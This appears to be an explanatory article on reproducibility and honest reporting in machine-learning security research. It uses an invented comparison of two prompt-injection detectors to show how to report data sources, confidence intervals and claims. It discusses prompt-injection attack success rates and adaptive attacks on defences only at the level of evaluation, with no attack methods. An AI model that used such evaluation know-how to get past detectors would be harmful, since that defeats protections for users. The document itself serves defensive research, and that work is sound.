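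Authors share code more often than they report uncertainty. About 80% of the backdoor-defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed provide code. But shared code doesn't always work. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) describes a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from four security conferences over a decade. Only 40% came with code or other materials, and 44% of those ran. Committees set up to check these materials had brought no statistically significant improvement.

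Newer results look better, though they cover only papers whose authors submitted materials. secartifacts, a site that publishes the committees' findings, lists 114 submissions for NDSS 2026, of which 97 worked and 70 reproduced the paper's results. For IEEE S&P 2026, the committee reproduced the results of 37 of the 56 papers with available materials. A paper without a "reproduced" mark hasn't necessarily failed, because the check can be optional, as it is at USENIX.

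### A full report for one invented detector

A full report has a data part and a statistical part. In the data part, authors list every data source that influenced the new defence or a baseline. For each source, they give the amount and kind of labels, what they used it for, whether others can get it, and any known overlap with the test cases. In the statistical part, they give the number of test cases and training runs, the unit of resampling, the difference with its confidence interval, and the method of calculation. They also list every comparison they made and every choice they fixed before running the test.

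Here is an example report comparing two invented prompt-injection detectors, Sieve and the older Mesh. Sieve's developers tested Mesh both as released and after retraining it on Sieve's data. An attack counts as successful if the detector lets the injected text through, so the test needs no separate judge.

| Source | Amount and labels | Use | Availability | Known overlap with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
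| Text used to pretrain the language model inside both detectors | Undisclosed | Starting weights for both | Model public, text withheld | Unknown |
| Public prompts | 20,000, half labelled as attacks | Training Sieve and retrained Mesh | Public | Near-copies of 3 of the 60 test attacks |
| Generated tool outputs | 4,000, half with injections | Training Sieve and retrained Mesh | Released with the paper | None found |
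| Mesh's original training set | About 5,000 prompts, according to its developers | Training Mesh as released | Withheld | Unknown |
| Validation outputs | 1,000, half with injections | Choosing among 20 settings each for Sieve and retrained Mesh | Released with the paper | Same applications, different attacks |
| Failures that Sieve's developers read | 50 missed injections from the validation outputs | Redesigning Sieve's input format | Released with the paper | Same applications, different attacks |
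| Calibration outputs | 2,000, all harmless | Setting every threshold to a 1% false-positive rate | Released with the paper | Same applications, no shared outputs |

The statistical part covers the final test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test cases | 60 attacks, each placed in 10 tool outputs, plus 3,000 harmless outputs |
| Unit of resampling | The attack, with its 10 outputs kept together |
| Training runs | 5 for Sieve, 5 for retrained Mesh, and the single released version of Mesh |
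| Attack success rate | Sieve 14%, retrained Mesh 19%, Mesh as released 31% |
| False-positive rate in the test | Sieve 1.2%, retrained Mesh 1.1%, Mesh as released 0.9% |
| Main difference: Sieve against retrained Mesh | 5 points (95% interval 0.8 to 9.2) |
| Same difference without the 3 overlapping attacks | 4.8 points (0.5 to 9.1) |
| Second difference: Sieve against Mesh as released | 17 points (12.1 to 21.9) |
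| Method | Paired percentile bootstrap with 10,000 draws, resampling attacks, training runs and calibration outputs, and resetting the thresholds in each draw |
| Comparisons made | The two above, with one check for overlap |
| Fixed before the test | The main comparison, the attacks, the 1% limit, the number of runs, and a margin of 3 points for a useful gain |

A typical abstract might describe these results as follows:

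> Sieve sets a new state of the art in prompt-injection detection, cutting attack success by more than half.

The report supports a narrower sentence:

> Sieve let through 14% of injections and Mesh 19% (difference 5 percentage points, 95% interval 0.8 to 9.2) in a test of 60 fixed attacks at a false-positive rate of about 1%. Both defences had the same training data and number of tuning trials.

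"More than half" is true only in comparison with Mesh as released. Retraining and retuning Mesh accounts for 12 of the 17 points, which leaves 5 for Sieve's design. Those 5 points may include some benefit from the 50 failures that Sieve's developers read, since nobody did the same for Mesh, so the new sentence mentions equal data and trials but not equal effort.

Comparing Sieve with one rival can't establish that it is the state of the art. The results don't establish that the gain is useful either, because the confidence interval extends below the paper's 3-point margin. "Fixed" means that nobody designed an attack specifically for Sieve, and Carlini and colleagues consider tests without such an attack to be of very limited value.

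The rewritten sentence and the main differences in data belong in the body of the paper, because reviewers at NeurIPS and USENIX don't have to read appendices. The two tables can go in an appendix, which doesn't count towards the page limit at NeurIPS.

### Cheap and costly items

Much of the report consists of facts the authors already know, such as the sources and amounts of data, the model versions, the thresholds and the number of settings tried. Listing the planned comparisons before the test takes minutes. Searching the training data for exact copies of test items and running a paired bootstrap over saved results are also quick. The results for every test case fit in one small file, and publishing it lets readers run other comparisons themselves.

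Looking for paraphrases of test items takes more work, because someone has to decide which matches are close enough to matter. Retraining the baselines, repeating training runs and designing an adaptive attack for each defence take a lot of compute or labour.

Sieve's developers needed 50 training runs, half of them to retrain Mesh. They tried 20 settings for each of the two detectors, then did five final runs of each. Done one after another, the 50 runs take about two days if each takes an hour, and nearly a year if each takes a week. Only eight of them repeat the final training, so a team that has already tuned both methods can often manage the repeats.

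Carlini and colleagues also note that researchers who re-evaluated a group of defences from 2018 spent five times as long re-implementing them as testing their security. Authors who release working code and the exact model they tested therefore save later teams a lot of work.

The objection that these standards require too much computing power is strongest for large models. Requiring five runs of everything would shut out groups with little computing power, and might push researchers towards small models that few people use. A team that can't run the repeats or retrain the baselines can still report an interval over test cases, as long as it limits its claim to what that interval supports.

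### Confidential training data

A company that can't publish its training set because of privacy, licences or competition can still report the size and kind of each source, the date collection ended, and the number of test items found in the training data. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers withheld their training text but published its overlap with their test sets. If even the amounts are secret, the entry should be "undisclosed", and the company shouldn't attribute its product's better results to the design.

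Some developers may also worry that publishing the attacks in a training set would show attackers what is missing from it. Carlini and colleagues accept some secrets in a defence, but expect that the defender can easily replace them and the attacker can't extract them. Replacing a training set means collecting new data and retraining the detector, so it doesn't fit the first condition well. Privacy and licensing are stronger reasons for withholding data.

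Outsiders can't easily verify a company's figures. Keita and Homan propose that an independent program observe each experiment and sign a record of the results, so that authors can't alter them later. The program would also count failed runs, which would expose some selective reporting, but it wouldn't detect runs done elsewhere. To protect confidential data, it may record a dataset's size but never its contents. It could therefore help confirm the amounts in a data budget but couldn't check for overlap with the test data.

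### Answers by rote

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list "mindlessly" and include this warning among its most important items. They point out that a useless defence could meet every recommendation and that some of the strongest defences don't meet them all.

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, give some idea of how common careless checklist answers are. They analysed the answers published with papers at EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference. In the main track, 45% of the explanations for a "no" were empty or had at most ten words. A short explanation can be enough, so contradictions are clearer evidence of carelessness. At least one appeared in 281 of the 1,809 checklists, such as a "no" to using any datasets or other research materials followed by a "yes" to having documented them.

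Jinnath and Zhao also describe an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, in which some authors gave the same answer to every question. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. This may be because better papers earn more of them, but authors who notice the pattern have a reason to answer "yes" even when it isn't true. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that when NeurIPS asked reviewers in 2019 whether the answers had been useful for evaluating a submission, 34% of responses were "yes".

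Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for explanations, which would rule out empty ones but might only produce longer evasive ones. Asking for specific entries should work better. An author who has reported the spread over three training runs can answer "yes" to a question about error bars without noticing that this spread leaves out the uncertainty from the test cases. An author who has to enter the unit of resampling and the number of units is more likely to notice, and a reviewer can compare those entries with the results.

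Dishonest authors can invent entries as easily as they can tick boxes, so someone also has to check the entries. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* describes a 2026 scheme for doing this, in which authors identify the code behind each figure and table in the main text. An AI agent examines the code, runs it where feasible and compares the output with the published numbers. It then drafts questions about any discrepancies, and authors must answer those that pass a further approval step. An agent could check a paired interval in the same way, or search released training data for test items. It could not discover the 50 failures that Sieve's developers read unless the developers had recorded them.
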